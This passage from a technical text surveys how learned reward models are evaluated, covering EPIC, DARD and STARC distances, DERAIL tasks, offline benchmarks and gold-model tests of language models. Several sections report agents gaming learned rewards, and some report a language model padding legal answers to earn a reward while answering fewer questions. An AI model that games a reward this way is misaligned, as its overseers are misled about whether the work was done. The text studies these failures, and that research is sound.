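On a test task, the experimenter can compare the learned reward with the true one without training an agent. Potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant change a reward's values but not the best policy, so subtracting one reward from the other can show a difference even when both have the same best policy. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores both changes, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

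The first step removes any potential shaping by converting each reward function to a *canonical form*. For a transition from state $s$ by action $a$ to state $s'$, this is

$$C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $s$ and landing in a random state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random starting states. To see why this works, suppose somebody has added the shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, and let $\bar\Phi$ be the average potential of a random state. Each part of the formula changes as follows:

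| Part of the formula | Change caused by shaping |
|---|---|
| $R(s, a, s')$ | $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ |
| $\gamma\, m(s')$ | $\gamma^2\bar\Phi - \gamma\Phi(s')$ |
| $-m(s)$ | $\Phi(s) - \gamma\bar\Phi$ |
| $-\gamma\,\bar m$ | $\gamma\bar\Phi - \gamma^2\bar\Phi$ |

The four changes add up to zero, so the shaped and unshaped rewards have the same canonical form. In the three-state example, if all states are equally likely, both the true and the learned reward average 2, whatever the starting state. The formula therefore adds $2\gamma - 2 - 2\gamma = -2$ to every reward. The true rewards become 1, 0 and −1, and the learned ones become 1, −1 and 0.

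The second step measures the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a *coverage distribution*, which is a chosen set of transitions. Correlation ignores scale. With equal weight on every transition, the average product of the two rewards is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3 and the variance of each is 2/3, so $\rho = 0.5$. The last step turns the correlation into a *Pearson distance*:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.5}{2}} = 0.5$$

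A distance of 0 means the two rewards are equivalent on the transitions covered, about 0.71 means they are uncorrelated, and 1 means they are exact opposites. The model that earned a perfect scaled return is therefore far from the true reward.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits an agent's *regret*, the true return it loses by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. For finitely many states and actions,

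$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1 - \gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

$\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the true rewards. $K$ is large if either policy often makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution, and there is no bound if either makes a transition that the distribution leaves out. The result holds in any environment where the distribution includes every transition the two policies make, including one where A is closed.

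In practice the guarantee is loose. Dividing by $1 - \gamma$ roughly converts a loss per step into a loss over a whole run. Even with $K = 1$, a distance of 0.5 allows a loss per step of eight times the size of the rewards, which is too large to rule anything out. The evidence that EPIC is useful comes mainly from experiments. Gleave and colleagues trained agents in a simulated maze with several learned rewards, then trained new agents in a maze with the wall moved. They took the coverage distribution from a random policy, an expert policy or a mixture of the two. The table shows the distances for the random policy and the mixture.

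| Reward | EPIC distance, random coverage | EPIC distance, mixed coverage | Return, first maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations (version 1) | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations (version 2) | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

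Except in the last row, a small distance measured in the first maze predicted a good return in both mazes. The researchers designed Mirage to defeat the measure. It is the true reward plus a spot on the far side of the wall that gives more reward than the goal. A random policy rarely reaches that spot, so Mirage looked better under random coverage than the reward learned from comparisons. Its distance was nearly zero under expert coverage. Only the mixture revealed the fault, because the expert led the agent around the wall and the random actions took it off the direct route. We therefore shouldn't trust an EPIC distance without knowing which transitions were used to compute it.

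### Distances that take the environment into account

EPIC pairs up states at random, so it also asks the reward model about transitions that can't happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward model has never seen anything like this, and its answer is arbitrary. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could actually follow:

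$$C_T(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\, m_T(s') - m_T(s) - \gamma\, n(s, s')$$

$m_T(s)$ is the average reward for a random action in $s$, counting only next states that can follow $s$. $n(s, s')$ is the average reward for moving from a state that can follow $s$ to one that can follow $s'$. Such a move may still be impossible, but the two states will usually be close together. Wulfe and colleagues report that DARD predicted agents' performance considerably better than EPIC did on learned rewards in a multi-agent navigation task and a robot-arm task. But DARD needs a model of the environment and is less suitable if the environment may change after training.

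Skalse and colleagues object that nobody has shown a small DARD distance limits regret. They also criticise EPIC's bound because it compares the loss with the size of the rewards, not with how much the agent's choices can change the total reward. Suppose the parcel robot's true reward also includes 100 for every step in daylight and −100 for every step at night. The robot can't affect the time of day, so policies differ only in the reward they earn from parcels and vases. A learned reward with the same daylight term but the opposite sign on everything else would rank all policies in reverse order. Its EPIC distance from the true reward could still be close to zero, because the daylight term dominates the correlation.

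Their own family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), has three steps. The first again puts each reward into a standard form. One way is to choose any fixed policy $\pi$, such as a random one, and compute

$$c(R)(s, a, s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s, a, S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right]$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ from state $s$, and $S'$ is drawn from the states that can follow $s$ and $a$. The result is how much better action $a$ is than what $\pi$ does on average in that state. This removes shaping and differences that average out over the possible next states. If driving past a narrow shelf breaks a vase half the time, a penalty of 1 per broken vase and a penalty of 0.5 per pass give every policy the same expected return, so STARC treats them as equal.

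The second step divides the standardised reward by its size, and the third measures the distance between the two results. If both steps use Euclidean length, the largest possible distance is 2. The three-state rewards are 1 apart while A is open. When A closes and is excluded from the calculation, the distance rises to 2, because the true reward is higher for B than for C by the same amount that the learned reward is lower.

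Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance $d$ limits regret from both sides. They define regret more broadly than Gleave and colleagues do. Take any two policies where the learned reward rates the second at least as highly as the first, and ask how much true return an agent could lose by switching to the second. Let $\ell$ be the largest such loss, as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst possible true returns. Then

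$$L\,d \le \ell \le U\,d$$

where $L$ and $U$ are positive constants for a given environment and choice of distance.

We can see why both bounds hold by describing each policy as a list of how often it makes each transition, with later transitions counting for less. The policy's return is found by multiplying each frequency by the reward for that transition and adding the results. We can treat the list as a point in space and the reward function as a vector. The return is then how far the point lies in the vector's direction, multiplied by the vector's length. The first step of STARC removes any part of the vector that doesn't affect the order of the policies, and the second removes differences in length. After both steps, the learned and true rewards differ, in effect, only by the angle between their vectors.

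If the angle between the learned and true reward directions is small, even a large policy change that increases the learned reward can't reduce the true reward by much, which gives the upper bound. The lower bound holds because, whenever the angle isn't zero, some policy change increases the learned reward and reduces the true one. EPIC has no lower bound, because it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

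Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. But STARC distances are harder to estimate in larger environments. In a simulated task with a robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards whose true distance is 0. They attribute this to sampling noise, which can only add to the estimate. The estimates still put four altered rewards in the expected order, so they were accurate enough to rank reward models but not to measure how good any of them was.

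Computing any of the three distances requires the true reward, so they are available only on test tasks. They are worth reporting next to the scaled return, since a low return with a small distance suggests that the reward model isn't the problem.

### Four causes of a bad result

None of these measures explains why a test went badly. Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes:

1. The reward model fits the labels badly.
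2. The agent fails to maximise the learned reward.
3. The labeller makes mistakes.
4. The labeller wants something other than the true reward.

When a synthetic labeller follows the true reward, it rules out the last two. To check the first, Ibarz and colleagues cut the trained agent's play into stretches of 25 or 1,000 steps and plotted each stretch's learned reward against its true reward. If the two rewards agree up to scale and a constant, all the points lie on a straight line. With synthetic labels, the points were reasonably close to a straight line in most games, especially over the longer stretches. The researchers concluded that a poor fit was not the problem in those games.

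These plots cover only the play of one successful agent per game, so they can't reveal errors on behaviour that this agent avoided. Summarising a plot as a single number is also difficult. Gleave and colleagues tried correlating the returns of whole runs and found that potential shaping distorts the result when runs start in different states. In one simple task, this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while the EPIC distance was below 0.001.

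The second cause is easy to check on a test task. The experimenter uses the learned reward to score an agent trained on the true reward. If that agent scores higher than the agent trained on the learned reward, the latter has failed to maximise the reward it was trained on. The parcel robot trained on the model that ignores vases delivered nine parcels, for a learned return of 18, and the robot trained on the true reward delivered eight, for 16. The first robot scored higher on the learned reward, so the reward model was at fault. If it had delivered only six parcels, for a learned return of 12, we would suspect the reinforcement learning algorithm.

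Ibarz and colleagues made the synthetic labeller give wrong answers at various rates, to separate the effect of labellers' mistakes from the effect of their having different aims. Their human labellers made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. Synthetic mistakes at that rate did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. When human labels lead to much worse results than synthetic labels with the same error rate, the labellers probably had aims other than the true reward.

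The human labels did clearly worse in Montezuma's Revenge, Breakout and Pong, and the plots showed that the learned reward had diverged from the score in all three. Montezuma's Revenge has no penalty for dying, but the labeller marked down clips in which the player died, and the agent became passive. In Breakout and Pong, the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could then increase its learned reward by letting the ball drop, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

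In Qbert, the plots for human labels looked bad over 25 steps but good over 1,000. The labeller had not distinguished between covering one tile and covering two, but such errors largely evened out over the longer stretch.

In Seaquest, the agent also never learned to bring its submarine up for air, with either kind of label. To keep the end of the game from leaking information about the task, Ibarz and colleagues had replaced it with a small penalty, as in the 2017 experiments. This change made staying under water the best strategy, because the agent could shoot enemies for longer, which was worth more than the penalty.

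### Small tasks that isolate one fault

Atari games and simulated robots are slow to train on, and a bad score could have any of these causes. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) instead uses very small tasks that each test one thing, much as programmers write short tests for single functions. The researchers ran each algorithm 15 times per task and scaled the returns so that a random policy scored 0 and the best possible policy scored 1. For the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, a synthetic labeller compared the agent's runs using the true reward.

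*RiskyPath* tests whether an algorithm handles chance correctly. The agent can take a safe route that reaches a goal with reward 1 in two steps, or a short cut that leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state with reward −100. The short cut's average return is (1 − 100)/2 = −49.5, but its best outcome is better than the safe route because the agent reaches the goal sooner. An older algorithm, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, does badly because it assumes that a demonstrator can control luck and so choose any run with a high return. A later version that corrects this assumption does well. The 2017 method avoids the problem because it assigns rewards to single steps and the agent works out the odds itself.

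*EarlyTerm* tests for a bias towards long or short runs, which could be mistaken for skill on a single ordinary task. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the run. In one version every step earns a reward of 1, so the agent should keep going, and in the other every step earns −1, so it should stop at once. An algorithm that always prefers long runs gets a perfect score on the first version and does worse than random on the second. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of one imitation learning algorithm and found that two were biased towards long runs and the third towards short ones.

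The 2017 method had no consistent bias on EarlyTerm, but its results ranged from perfect to no better than random. The implementation compared clips of equal length, which all have the same total reward here, so the labels contained no information. The reward model therefore kept its random initial values, and the agent did well only if those values happened to have the right sign. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this problem by using runs of fixed length.

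*Branching* tests exploration. The agent makes ten two-way choices in a row and gets a reward only if all ten are right. A random policy succeeds on average once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ runs. The training budget of 500,000 steps allows 50,000 runs, or about 49 successes if the agent keeps acting at random. The reward model learns from a success only if that run is included in a comparison, and it needs several such successes before its predictions change much. The 2017 method often failed on this task, while algorithms that imitate an expert did well because the demonstrations show them the right choices.

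Freire and colleagues think the cause lies in the loop itself, because the clips for comparison come from an agent that is already maximising the current reward model. If this agent reaches an excellent state it has never visited, the reward model's prediction for that state is more or less random, so it is probably lower than the prediction for some decent state the agent has already visited. The agent then learns to avoid the excellent state, so no clip of it reaches the labeller and the mistake remains. Here the reward model fits its labels, the agent maximises the learned reward and the labeller makes no errors, so a check for Ibarz and colleagues' four causes would find nothing wrong.

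A further experiment gave this explanation some support. In a task where the agent has to reach the centre of a grid, the researchers added random numbers to its observations. A moderate amount of this noise raised the average score, possibly because it made the agent's behaviour less predictable and the clips more varied. With much more noise, the score fell again because the true reward became harder to learn.

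They then tried three changes to the method:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Train the policy more slowly, so that it stays random for longer | Slightly better on Branching |
| Take a random action 10% of the time when recording runs for comparison | Better on Branching, and about as good or better on every other task |
| Give a bonus for states and actions that are rare in the comparisons | Better on Branching, but poor on two tasks with very many possible states |

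The bonus probably made the agent explore too much when there was always something new to find. Adding random actions was the safest of the three, and it takes only a few lines of code. Freire and colleagues used one later implementation of the 2017 method and left most of its settings at their defaults, so the size of these effects may differ with other implementations or settings.

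## When a test task gives the wrong verdict

A high score on the hidden reward is good evidence that a method learned the reward only if an agent that learned nothing would score worse. On several popular test tasks, such an agent scores just as well. Other tests mislead because people would answer the comparisons differently from the synthetic labeller, or because the researchers used the hidden reward to choose their settings.

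### Passing with a constant reward

Like the rule for ending a run, the recordings that an agent learns from can reveal the task. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent trains on a fixed set of recordings and never acts in the environment during training. This suits learning from comparisons, because labellers can compare clips from the recordings without anyone having to run a half-trained robot. Researchers often use D4RL, a public collection of recordings that includes the true reward for every step.

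In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) checked whether 17 of these datasets can test a reward-learning method. They trained agents with the true rewards, with every reward set to zero, and with every reward set to the dataset's average. One dataset contains recordings of a half-trained agent controlling the one-legged hopper. Agents trained on it earned 1,152 with the true rewards and 1,193 with a constant reward.

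To find tasks where the reward matters, they calculated how far performance falls without it:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max(J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{best}},\, 0)}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{worst}}}$$

$J_{\text{true}}$ is the return after training on the true reward. $J_{\text{best}}$ and $J_{\text{worst}}$ are the highest and lowest of the returns from training on the constant reward, training on the zero reward, and following a random policy. In a small maze, training on the true reward gave a return of 104.4, and the other three returns ranged from 49.5 to 56.5, so the degradation is (104.4 − 56.5)/(104.4 − 49.5) = 87%. The degradation for the hopper is zero.

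Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20%, which left five tasks: two mazes, a traffic-merging task, a simulated kitchen, and the cheetah robot with recordings of random movement. The cheetah only just reached the threshold. The kitchen is a doubtful choice, because the rounded scores for the true reward and the zero reward are both 0.3.

The table gives scaled returns, where a random policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 1. The learned rewards come from synthetic comparisons of pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement.

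| Recordings | Constant reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| Medium maze | −0.16 | 0.86 |
| Merging traffic | −0.73 | 0.89 |
| Cheetah, random agent | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| Cheetah, half-trained agent | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Hopper, half-trained agent | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Hopper, all experience from partial training | 1.08 | 0.98 |

Without the constant-reward control, the 0.98 in the last row would look nearly perfect. The 0.86 in the medium maze is lower, but it is much better evidence that the method learned something.

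These scores come from advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an algorithm that copies the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out well. The weight is $e^{A/c}$, where $A$ is how much better the action did than expected in that state and $c$ is a constant. If every reward is zero, $A$ is always zero and every weight is 1, so the agent just imitates the recordings. If the recordings show a good player, the agent plays well without any reward. But the maze recordings show a ball travelling between random points, so imitating them doesn't take the ball to the goal.

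Degradation can also be low because the algorithm fails with any reward, not because the recordings are good enough to copy. On recordings of an expert cheetah, AWR earned only 468 with the true reward, compared with 4,096 on recordings of the half-trained one. It seems to have failed on the expert data whatever the reward, and such a task can't distinguish good reward models from bad ones either.

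### Why a wrong reward can work

Agents trained on wrong rewards sometimes do better than the recordings they learned from, so imitation doesn't fully explain their performance. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. They tried zero rewards, random rewards between 0 and 1, and the true rewards with their signs reversed. On some hopper datasets, agents trained on these wrong rewards hopped further and fell less than agents that imitated the recordings, and a few beat agents trained on the true reward.

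The explanation begins with *pessimism*, the assumption in many offline algorithms that unfamiliar actions turn out badly. An offline agent can't try an action to see what happens, so without this assumption it may overestimate actions that the recordings rarely show. One simple version subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the action appears in a given state. An action with 100 examples gets a tenth of the penalty of an action with one.

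Suppose we have recordings of the parcel robot that stop whenever it falls down the stairs. A full run lasts 200 steps, and the reward for each step can range from −1 to 1. The true reward is 0.5 for each step that the robot stays upright. If its sign is reversed, a robot that falls after 20 steps collects −10, and one that stays upright for the whole run collects −100, so it seems that the agent should learn to fall down the stairs on purpose.

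But the recordings contain nothing after the fall. A fully pessimistic algorithm assumes the worst possible reward, −1, for each of the missing 180 steps:

$$\text{fall: } -10 - 180 = -190 \qquad\qquad \text{stay upright: } -100$$

The agent stays upright because the reward for doing so, though negative, is better than the assumed alternative.

This works only if the agent treats what follows a fall as unknown. If the recordings marked the fall as the end of the task, with no further reward or penalty, falling would bring a total penalty of 10, and staying upright a total penalty of 100. When Li and colleagues trained hoppers and walkers on wrong rewards, they removed the transitions that marked such endings.

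Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the recordings a *survival instinct*. In effect, the agent maximises whatever reward it has, but considers only policies that keep it in familiar situations. If all those policies are good, even a reversed reward leads to a good one. They proved a version of this for algorithms that are pessimistic enough. The proof assumes recordings for which an agent that stays within them, while maximising any of the wrong rewards under consideration, is still nearly optimal under the true reward.

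The longest recordings are often the best ones, because people stop recording when something goes wrong. This link between length and quality largely disappeared in hopper and walker datasets that mixed the behaviour of many policies, and wrong rewards there generally did worse than the true one. The cheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length can't indicate quality, and wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation.

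Li and colleagues suggest training with all three wrong rewards and calculating

$$\text{data bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max(J^* - J_{\text{worst}},\, 0)}$$

where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is now the lowest return from the three wrong rewards. If $J^*$ is 100 and the worst of them earns 80, the bias is 100/20 = 5. If even the worst earns 100, the bias is infinite, as it was for two of the expert datasets. A high value means that the dataset is a poor test of reward learning.

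Whether the true reward works better than a constant one depends on the algorithm as well as the recordings. With AWR, a constant reward beat the true one on the hopper's mixed recordings, whereas Li and colleagues found that the true reward usually helped on those recordings. Researchers should therefore compare the two rewards using the algorithm they plan to use.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the true reward with all three wrong rewards on every dataset it uses. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) mainly uses a different set of robot tasks to avoid the problem. But other work from 2026 still uses the hopper and walker recordings.

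### Labels from programs and labels from people

Even where the reward matters, a test with a synthetic labeller checks only whether the method can learn from that labeller. In the Preference Transformer paper, Kim and colleagues compared their own choices with a synthetic labeller's and described the disagreement as "quite high across all tasks".

In one example, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. The synthetic labeller preferred the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal. A person preferred the other clip, because in the first one the robot had flipped over and could not walk the rest of the way.

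The labellers disagreed because the humans had been told to mark down a fallen robot even if it was closer, not because either labeller was careless. The simulated labellers in the B-Pref benchmark from Lee and colleagues can't reproduce this kind of disagreement. They can be programmed to forget, answer at random or decline to answer, but they all judge by the true reward and have no separate rule for fallen robots.

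A difference like this could change which method looks best. Kim and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on both kinds of label. The table shows average scores on four walking and hopping datasets.

| Reward model | Synthetic labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| Older network that uses earlier steps (LSTM) | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Preference Transformer | 80.1 | 83.7 |

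The LSTM is the best of the three with synthetic labels, but the Preference Transformer is the best with human labels. This reversal depends on one hopper dataset, where the Preference Transformer scored 39 with synthetic labels and 69 with human ones, each with a standard deviation of around 30. Without that dataset, the order is the same for both kinds of label, as it is in the mazes and on the robot-arm tasks.

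Other studies found differences in performance but no reversal. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, compared their method with two versions of the Preference Transformer that used different offline algorithms. Synthetic labels made one version perform much worse but had little effect on the other version or on their own method, which stayed ahead on average. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with synthetic labels and 75.5 with human labels across seven datasets. Most scores were close, but one walking score fell from 108 to 91.

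Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *MENTOR*, concluded that synthetic labels could replace human ones in their experiments. In their system, one policy picks intermediate goals, which labellers compare, and another policy tries to reach them. Human and synthetic labels differed on 10% to 20% of the comparisons, but agents trained on either kind learned at similar rates, and much faster than agents without labels.

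This is weak evidence that the labels are interchangeable, since the researchers ran the human-label condition only once per task. Their tasks were also unusually forgiving. Labellers mostly had to judge which intermediate goal was closer to the final one, which leaves little room for disagreement. The policy that moved the robot had its own written reward for reaching each intermediate goal, so bad labels could send the robot to the wrong place but couldn't make it learn to move badly.

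Shin and colleagues had a similar result in the medium maze, where labellers only had to teach the agent the location of a goal. With labels from six volunteers, their method reached a scaled return of 0.87, almost the same as with synthetic labels. Synthetic labels seem to be a reasonable substitute when the task has one obvious criterion. When people care about several things at once, researchers should at least measure how often human and synthetic labels agree on the same pairs. They should also use human labels to repeat the main comparison between methods.

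### Settings that only the true reward could choose

Suppose a researcher trains the parcel robot with eight different settings and gets true returns of 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13 and 14. The researcher reports the highest, 14. A reader then uses the method on a household task with no written reward and has to pick a setting without knowing which works best. If the results follow the same pattern, the reader can expect a return of 9, the average of the eight.

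The choice of algorithm can matter just as much. An and colleagues used the reward that the Preference Transformer learned from human labels with two offline algorithms, conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL), and got very different results.

| Recordings | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained agent and expert | 89.2 | 67.8 |
| Two-legged walker, half-trained agent and expert | 77.7 | 109.8 |

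CQL is better for the hopper and IQL for the walker, which isn't obvious in advance from the robots. Researchers can choose between the two by comparing true returns, which users of the method can't measure.

Published settings can still depend on the true reward. Kim and colleagues kept the original settings for IQL, which is better than tuning them again, but IQL's designers presumably chose those settings using true returns on similar tasks. Shin and colleagues chose AWR because it worked well across their tasks, and they presumably judged that by the true reward too.

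A fairer procedure is to tune on some tasks, fix every setting, and report results on others, much as Christiano and colleagues did when they moved on to backflips. Researchers can also use only information a user would have, such as accuracy on held-out comparisons or their own opinion of the agent's behavior in videos. Watching the videos would have revealed one failure An and colleagues describe, in which a hopper trained on 200 human comparisons learned to stand still.

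### Rewards simpler than what people want

The written reward for the walking and hopping robots combines forward speed, a penalty for effort and a bonus for staying upright. The owner of a household robot would also care about noise, doors left open and whether the cat is asleep on the stairs. Some of these matter only in certain situations, and nobody could list everything the owner cares about in advance. A method that learns three simple quantities from comparisons may not be able to learn what the owner wants.

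Kim and colleagues found that, with synthetic labels, the standard reward model and the Preference Transformer did about equally well at walking and hopping. But when they used 300 human comparisons to teach the hopper a double backflip, the Preference Transformer succeeded and the standard model failed. The standard model rewards each step without memory of earlier ones, so it can't easily tell the first rotation from the second. A test based on forward speed wouldn't reveal this limitation, because forward speed doesn't depend on what happened earlier.

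The usual reply is that a simple test can still expose a bad method. If a method can't recover "2 per parcel, minus 1 per vase" from thousands of perfect answers, we have little reason to trust it with the cat. This seems right when the reward model fails, but a low score can have other causes, such as the scarcity of early points in Enduro. If an agent trained on the true reward also fails, we learn little about the reward model from the test.

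### Tasks judged by people

Using tasks that have no written reward also avoids these problems. The MineRL BASALT competition, first held in 2021, set four such tasks in the video game Minecraft: finding a cave, making a waterfall, building an animal pen and building a village house. Entrants received plain-language descriptions of the tasks and recordings of people doing them. Human judges then watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and decided which had done better.

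A constant reward is very unlikely to lead an agent to build a house that suits a village. There is also no hidden score on which entrants could tune their settings. They can watch their agent and change whatever looks wrong, but a user of the method could do that too.

The disadvantage is the time that judging takes. Suppose six teams each enter one agent, and the organisers want 20 judgements for every pair of agents on each of four tasks. Six agents make 15 pairs, which means 15 × 4 × 20 = 1,200 comparisons, or 200 hours at ten minutes each. A rating system like the one used in chess can reduce the number of comparisons by inferring some results from others, but every new version of an agent still needs new judgements.

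Human judgements can show that one agent built a better house than another, but not whether the worse house was due to the reward model or the reinforcement learning algorithm.

Shin and colleagues tried a compromise that needed fewer resources. They recorded 1,000 runs in which a cart with a pole attached moved at random, then used comparisons to teach the cart three behaviours that a program can easily count. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 200, that the cart spent on each behaviour while staying in view.

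| Behaviour | In the recordings | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Swinging the pole clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Swinging the pole anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

All three agents learned from the same recordings, and two of them learned to swing the pole in opposite directions. No single constant reward could produce both results, so the comparisons must have caused the difference. But the count only partly measures success, because the comparisons favoured swinging the pole as fast as possible and the count doesn't measure speed.

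## Substitutes for a known reward when testing language models

The tests on robots and games had a true reward that was already written, but most of what people ask of a language model has none. If a user wants help telling a friend about moving abroad, a program can count the words in the reply but can't calculate how helpful it is. People can judge helpfulness, but a single training run may produce 300,000 replies, too many for people to judge. Researchers therefore treat another reward model's scores as the true reward, use questions with known answers, or test the learned reward model on a fixed set of comparisons.

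### A second reward model as the truth

A *gold reward model* does both jobs that the written reward did in the robot tests. It labels the comparisons, and later it scores the result:

1. Choose a strong reward model to serve as the gold model.
2. Generate responses to many prompts, and let the gold model pick the better one in each pair.
3. Train a new reward model, the proxy, on those labels.
4. Train the policy on the proxy's scores.
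5. Score the policy's responses with the gold model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design in 2022 to trace how the gold score rises and then falls as training continues. In a recent example, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, averaged two gold models with 8 billion parameters each and trained much smaller proxies and policies. They put the proxy and gold scores on the same scale, then calculated how much of the proxy's gain the gold model did not confirm:

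$$\text{unconfirmed share} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}}$$

If training raises the proxy score by 2 and the gold score by 1.2, the unconfirmed share of the proxy gain is 0.4. This share ended between 0.41 and 0.66 in the four combinations of policy and proxy. The gold score levelled off during training but hardly fell.

Like a synthetic labeller, a gold model rules out labelling mistakes as the cause of a bad result. It also makes large experiments affordable. Wang and colleagues trained proxies on 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons. Human labels for the largest set would have cost \$80,000 at a dollar per comparison, the low end of Lambert's estimate. Wang and colleagues then used each proxy for *best-of-n selection*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With 64 responses per prompt, the unconfirmed share fell from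 0.42 to 0.25 to 0.17 as the training set grew.

The gold model is only another reward model, so it can have errors of its own. Suppose it overrates bullet points, adding 0.5 to any response that uses them, and the proxy learns to do the same from its labels. The policy then turns every answer into a bulleted list. Both scores rise by 0.5 and the unconfirmed share is zero, although readers may like the new answers less. The test measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so it can't detect an error that both models share.

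The proxy shares some of the gold model's errors because it learns from that model's labels, and it may share others because the two models have a common origin. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges both problems. Its gold model and proxies all come from the Qwen3 family, and a limited audit of the gold model's verdicts was inconclusive.

Wang and colleagues checked their gold models more thoroughly. The two models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, agreed on 91.4% of pairs. Both belong to the series presented in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), whose models were trained on the same collection of preferences, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with unrelated models. Two AI judges from an unrelated family agreed with the gold score on 85% and 86% of pairs, and a third, from yet another family, agreed on 87% of the pairs it decided.

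The researchers also asked the model factual questions and suggested wrong answers. The proxies gave about the same reward whether or not the model adopted the suggestion. The gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower when the model adopted it, so the gold models could detect a kind of mistake that the proxies missed. But this check requires questions whose right answers are already known.

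### Questions with known answers

If a question has a known answer, researchers can train the policy on a reward computed without the answer key, then use the key to measure accuracy. The key serves the same purpose as the hidden game score. Its main advantage over a gold model is that there is no reason to expect it to share the reward model's errors.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), an AI judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and this estimate was the policy's reward. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers from each run against the answer key. Throughout the 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the fraction of answers that were correct. If the policy had learned to fool the judge, the reward would have risen above the true accuracy. However, 100 steps is a short run compared with the 600 that Wang and colleagues used.

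Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, show what a failure looks like. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions, with a reward for sounding like a lawyer:

$$r = 1.0\,c + 0.7\,l + 0.3\,w$$

Here $c$, $l$ and $w$ are the numbers of citations, legal terms and words. The formula measures each in standard deviations above the model's starting average and caps it at 3. Correctness had no effect on the reward. The table shows the results on 320 test questions.

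| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses that gave a yes-or-no answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points mostly because the model stopped giving answers, so the drop doesn't show that it became worse at law. It got 65.7% of the questions it answered right. If it had still answered 90% of the questions at that accuracy, its overall accuracy would have risen to 59%. The 65.7% is uncertain because it comes from only about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, the model answered five questions after training and got one right.

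The missing answers may be due to a limit on response length. Sahoo and Shenk instructed the model to put its answer last and limited responses to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reward for length kept increasing up to about 308 words, which would not fit. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many probably hit the limit before they reached the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate this explanation from a learned habit of not committing to an answer. Repeating the test with a higher limit would distinguish the two.

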